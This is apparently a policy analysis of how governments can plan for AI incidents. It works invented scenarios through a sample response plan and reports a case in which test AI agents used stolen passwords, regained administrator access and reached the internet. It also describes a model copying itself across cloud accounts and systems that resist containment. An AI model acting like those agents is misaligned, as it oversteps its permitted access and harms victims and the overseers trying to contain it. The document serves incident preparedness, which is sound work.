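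A plan is most likely to be forgotten when the leader changes. A week before President Trump took office in January 2017, Obama's team led Trump's incoming officials through an exercise that included a pandemic. By the time COVID-19 arrived, about two-thirds of those officials had left the government. Obama's staff had also written a 69-page pandemic playbook, which the Trump administration later described as dated and said it had replaced. It may have been right, but a handover that depends on one meeting and one document doesn't survive much staff turnover.

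New leaders should therefore get a short briefing in their first weeks and then make at least one decision in an exercise, on a bad phone line and with a deadline. In a 1982 nuclear exercise called Ivy League, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Ronald Reagan watched, partly because a president who plays himself reveals how he might act in a war. But if a stand-in always plays the part, nobody learns whether the leader understands the one-page brief. For AI exercises, the organisers could limit the risk of leaders playing themselves by letting only a few people see their part.

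Between exercises, a few simple measurements can show that a plan is decaying. The limits below are illustrative.

| Measure | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the leader's alternate | Call without warning, at night and at weekends | More than one call in ten takes over 15 minutes |
| Working contact details | Ring every number in the playbook each month | Any number for the first hour fails |
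| Trained staff | Count the people on the duty roster who have rehearsed in the past year | Fewer than three in four |
| Unfinished corrections | List those past their date | The same problem appears in two exercises running |
| Technical steps | Disconnect a test server and reconnect it | Nobody has done it since the equipment last changed |
| Developer's answer | Ask whether a sample of agent activity is theirs | No answer within an hour |

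Average times can be misleading. If officials usually reach the alternate in four minutes but one call in ten takes fifty, the average is under nine minutes and looks acceptable, but the plan would fail in one emergency out of ten.

Staff turnover weakens a plan more slowly. If 30 per cent of trained officials leave each year and nobody trains their successors, fewer than half of the original group remain after two years. An annual exercise for the whole group may not be enough, so new duty officers should rehearse the first hour before their first shift.

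## Five cases taken through one plan

Planners can find some faults in a plan before any rehearsal by working through a few awkward events on paper. The plan below, including its categories and numbers, is an invented example that no government uses. The five events that follow are also invented.

| Category | Trigger | Planned response | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent | A developer reports that its AI agent has entered a computer system without permission. | The developer stops the test and saves its logs. The system's owner changes its passwords. | CISA's duty officer, under the developer's written consent | 15 minutes to stop the test |
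| Essential service down | Payments, power, water, hospitals or emergency calls fail for 100,000 people for ten minutes, whatever the cause. | The operator isolates the faulty systems and switches to backups. CISA warns similar operators. | CISA's on-call director | 30 minutes, then a review every four hours |
| Unconfirmed AI warning | An AI system reports an attack that no independent source has confirmed. | Officers check a source that doesn't share the AI system's data. They may raise the alert, but nobody uses force. | The senior watch officer | One minute to begin the check. After 15 minutes without an answer, the president hears the case as unconfirmed. |
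| Small drones | A defence system requests permission to fire at unidentified drones too small to carry a person. | It fires if two sensors agree and no aircraft with people aboard is within a kilometre. | The air-defence commander, under an exception the president has signed | 20 seconds |

An event that fits no row goes to the president. So does any single action that meets the routing rule, for example because nobody can undo it or it affects another country, unless the president has signed an exception.

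If the plan works as its authors intended, it should give these answers:

| Event | Category | Time available | Can the action be undone? | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test agents enter another company's network | Escaped agent | 15 minutes | Yes, the developer can restart the test. | CISA's duty officer | The developer stops the test. |
| An attack stops bank payments | Essential service down | 30 minutes for the first steps, an hour for a counter-operation | Isolating the banks' systems can. The effects of a counter-operation abroad may not. | CISA's director at home, the president abroad | The systems stay isolated and the foreign server stays on. |
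| An AI tool reports a missile | Unconfirmed AI warning | 30 minutes | Raising the alert can. Retaliation can't. | The watch officer, but only the president for force | Nobody uses force. |
| Interceptors request permission to fire over a city | Small drones | 20 seconds | No | The air-defence commander | They hold fire, unless the commander has approved a firing period in advance. |
| A foreign model appears to be copying itself | None | About two hours | Suspending accounts can. Deleting files can't. | The president | Cloud companies suspend the accounts and keep the files. |

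### Test agents in another company's network

At 9:00 p.m., an AI developer phones CISA's duty officer. Agents in one of the developer's security tests, which it has just stopped, have used a stolen password to enter a freight company's network. By 10:00, the freight company has changed its passwords and found no damage. The duty officer notes that the agents have stopped and closes the case.

The officer has missed half of the event. At 8:20, a hospital software company had reported a break-in to the FBI. The company didn't know that AI agents were responsible, and the plan's trigger covers only reports from AI developers, so the FBI logged the break-in as an ordinary crime to look at in the morning. Agents in a second test of the same model were inside the company's network, using passwords that the first agents had left in an online storage account. They copied patient records until 6:00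 a.m.

Both companies had mentioned that storage account in their reports. An official comparing the two reports could have noticed the match by 10:00, eight hours before the copying ended.

A similar match revealed who was behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The report therefore dates OpenAI's discovery to 20 July, slightly later than press accounts had suggested. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, one more question that day might have revealed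 the connection three days earlier.

OpenAI also had trouble confirming that its agents had stopped. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to agents in a security test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down a service that agents had taken over. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. On 19 July, agents in a separate test regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version.

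The invented plan therefore needs three changes.

| Part of the entry | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer reports that its agent has entered a system without permission. | A developer or a victim reports a break-in that an AI agent may have carried out. |
| First actions | The developer stops the test. | The developer stops every test that uses the same model or can read what the agents left behind. Software compares the accounts, addresses and passwords involved with those in all break-ins from the past 30 days. |
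| Closing the case | The developer says that the agents have stopped. | Someone outside the test team has checked the logs, and no other open case matches. |

The new trigger will bring in a great many ordinary break-ins, since an AI agent may have carried out almost any of them. That volume is tolerable only if the software does the comparing and alerts a person when it finds a match.

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an outsider caused it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that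 this excludes actions resulting from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material that the agent reads. The invented trigger applies whether or not an outsider caused the action, because the developer has to stop the agent in either case.

The guidance recommends that developers set up a channel for reports from outsiders, which supports one of the changes. It also covers restarting, which the invented plan left out. Before restarting, developers should check that their monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies left their own severity scores for future work, so a duty officer can't yet use the guidance to decide how senior an official to wake.

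### An attack on bank payments

At 10:00 a.m., card payments and transfers stop at two large banks, and nobody knows why. By 11:00, engineers have found AI agents altering the banks' payment software and traced the agents' instructions to a server in an allied country. Payments at a third bank will probably stop within 90 minutes. US Cyber Command needs 30 minutes to disable the server, which leaves an hour to decide, but the server also handles calls for a regional ambulance service.

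The plan's trigger does not depend on the cause because outages and attacks can look alike at first. On 16 November 2026, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments across the United States. Microsoft's services had failed the previous Thursday, and an air traffic control failure had grounded all American flights the next day, so an official could easily have suspected a coordinated attack. Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* reports that all three failures had technical causes and that officials and company leaders called them unrelated.

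Two facts suggested that the fault was inside the bank. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the trouble to software that the bank had released that morning, and Zelle, a payment network that many banks share, was working normally. Neither fact rules out an attack, since an attacker can tamper with a software release. Isolating systems and switching to backups makes sense either way, but if the cause is a software bug, a counter-operation would only damage the server of someone uninvolved. Officials will probably face this uncertainty often. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, warned that the mixture of attacks and outages could be the "new norm" for years.

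Finding ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, in the banks' systems would be weak evidence that China was behind the attack. A Chinese engineer developed the tool, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*, but the code is public. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and others were misusing it and had sometimes gained privileged access to a victim's systems in under three hours.

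The 90-minute estimate may also be too long. In IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, the security consultant David Kennedy describes AI agents that broke into a client's network, stole data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. The client noticed about four and a half hours later. Nobody has independently verified this, but if attacks like it are common, a government will often hear about one after it is over. A counter-operation would then be too late to stop it, so officials should ask what the server is still doing before they ask who may disable it.

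The counter-operation goes to the president because it affects another country. The delegation test, which compares the harm from delay with the harm from a delegate's additional mistakes, supports this if officials make certain estimates. If they estimate a 25 per cent chance that the third bank fails before the president answers, at a cost of $400 million, the expected cost of delay is $100 million. They also estimate that a wrong operation, such as one that disables the ambulance service and leads the ally to stop sharing intelligence, would cost $5 billion. If Cyber Command's commander would order a wrong operation four percentage points more often than the president, mainly because the commander knows less about relations with the ally, the expected cost of delegating is $200 million.

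- Harm from delay: 0.25 × $400 million = $100 million
- Harm from additional mistakes: 0.04 × $5 billion = $200 million

The president should therefore keep the decision. Suppose instead that the ally has agreed in advance to such operations and moved its emergency services to other servers. A wrong operation might then cost $1 billion, and the harm from additional mistakes falls to $40 million, so the commander should decide. If a wrong operation would cost more than $2.5 billion, the president should decide. Officials can't price an alliance precisely, but they only have to judge whether the damage would be above or below that figure. They can also reduce the potential damage by talking to the ally beforehand.

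If the president can't be found within the hour, the server stays on. Officials can still phone the ally and ask it to switch the server off, which may be the best option anyway.

### A missile warning with low confidence

At 3:12 a.m., an AI tool that combines satellite images with intercepted radio traffic reports a 20 per cent chance that a foreign country has launched a missile at the United States. If it has, the missile will land at about 3:42. The infrared satellite that would normally detect a launch is out of service, but ground radar should detect any missile by 3:24. By 4:12, nothing has landed and the radar has detected nothing. The tool had misclassified a fire at a fuel depot as a launch.

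Before 3:24, the watch officer can alert interceptor crews and get the president's staff on the line, and can reverse both steps. Retaliation wouldn't stop the missile, and it would be urgent only if the attack could destroy the country's ability to retaliate later. One missile can't do that to a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea. Waiting 12 minutes for the radar therefore does little harm, and it still leaves the president 18 minutes if the radar confirms a launch. A warning of 200 missiles would create far more pressure to act early, but retaliating against a false alarm would be just as disastrous.

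In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm, although he was far from certain. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. A government can't count on having someone like Petrov on duty, so its plan should name the independent source the officer must check.

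### Interceptors over a city

At 8:15 p.m., radar picks up six small, unidentified drones 40 seconds from a full stadium. Autonomous interceptors can reach them in 20 seconds but need a person's permission to fire. The air-defence commander sees that two sensors agree and that no aircraft with people aboard is nearby, and gives permission. Within an hour, police find the wreckage of all six drones. Two carried explosives, and falling debris has injured three people.

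Suppose that half of such alerts involve armed drones, and that nine times out of ten the drones would arrive before the president could answer. The chance of harm from delay is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. An attack on the stadium would kill 80 people. A wrong shot might bring down an unnoticed police helicopter and kill 20, and the commander would order a wrong shot more often than the president would, by ten percentage points.

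- Harm from delay: 0.45 × 80 = 36 deaths
- Harm from additional mistakes: 0.10 × 20 = 2 deaths

Clearly, the commander should decide. But if the object is the size of an airliner and the other estimates stay the same, a wrong shot might kill 400 people in the air and on the ground. The expected harm from the commander's additional mistakes then rises to 40 deaths, so the president should decide, even though the answer will probably come too late. The two options would be equal if a wrong shot killed 360 people. This is why the category covers only drones too small to carry a person.

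The default for when nobody answers is harder to justify. If the interceptors always held fire, armed drones would kill an average of 40 people per alert (half of 80). If they always fired, wrong shots would kill an average of at most 10 (half of 20). These figures favour firing, but they assume that nobody exploits the rule. An enemy who knew about it could fly harmless drones near a police helicopter so that the interceptors hit the helicopter. As a compromise, the invented plan lets the commander approve firing in advance for a limited period, such as the two hours of a match, after clearing other aircraft from the area. Outside that period, the interceptors hold fire if nobody answers.

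### A model that copies itself

At 2:00 a.m., a cloud company calls CISA. A new customer has rented 20 servers and installed what appears to be a foreign laboratory's unreleased model on each. The model is now opening accounts with other cloud companies and copying itself there. By 3:00, there are about 57 copies in two countries, and the laboratory hasn't answered its phone. Nobody knows whether the model is acting on its own or a thief is directing it.

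None of the four categories fits. The model has paid for its servers, so it hasn't entered anything without permission, even under the amended trigger. No essential service has failed. The entry for an escaped agent doesn't fit either, because it relies on a developer who has agreed to stop the test, and here there may be no test and nobody willing to stop it.

The number of copies doubles every 40 minutes. Together, the cloud companies can find and suspend about 300 an hour. At 4:00 there will be 160 copies, and they would add about 290 more in the next hour. After that, the companies can't keep up by suspending accounts one at a time, so the president has about two hours to decide.

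In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. Breaking the connection that caused an accident usually ends it, so automatic circuit-breakers are enough. A resisting system adapts, so people have to authorise a series of increasingly severe measures, which could end with cutting off electricity. At 3:00 a.m. officials don't know which they are facing. Gruetzemacher sets detection and verification aside, so the framework doesn't help them find out. But its mildest measures for both include isolating the affected systems, so officials can start with that.

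Suspending the accounts does this, and the companies' own contracts probably allow it. The files stay where they are, so the companies can restore a lawful customer's service and investigators can examine the model. Meanwhile, the president has to decide whether to contact the foreign government, which may be the victim or the culprit, and what to do about copies abroad. Deciding when to reopen the accounts may be just as difficult. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on other machines, and that lifting the restrictions before removing them all would undo the containment. Officials should therefore agree on what evidence would justify reopening the accounts.

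Governments that prepare only for milder events may be unable to do much of this. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found only one group of capabilities that was needed solely in scenarios threatening human survival. That group, which this case calls for, is the ability to contain computing power, models, their deployment and the infrastructure they run on.

### A checklist for a real plan

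Anyone with access to a plan can ask these questions about each entry. A wrong phone number is easy to correct, but if the answer to the second, third or fourth question is no, the entry isn't ready to use.

1. Can the duty officer choose the category without knowing who caused the event or why?
2. Does the trigger work whoever reports the event, including a victim who doesn't know that AI is involved?
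3. Does every action have a named decision-maker, a deputy and a legal basis?
4. Do the minutes allowed for each step, added together, fit into the time before the action becomes useless?
5. What happens if nobody answers, and could an enemy take advantage of that?
6. Which actions affect another country, and has anyone asked that country about them?
7. Which estimate would change who should decide, and how far would it have to move?
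8. Who checks that the danger has ended, apart from the organisation that caused it?
9. What may officials do about an event that fits no category while they wait for the leader?
10. When did someone last try to make the plan fail, and what did its owners change afterwards?
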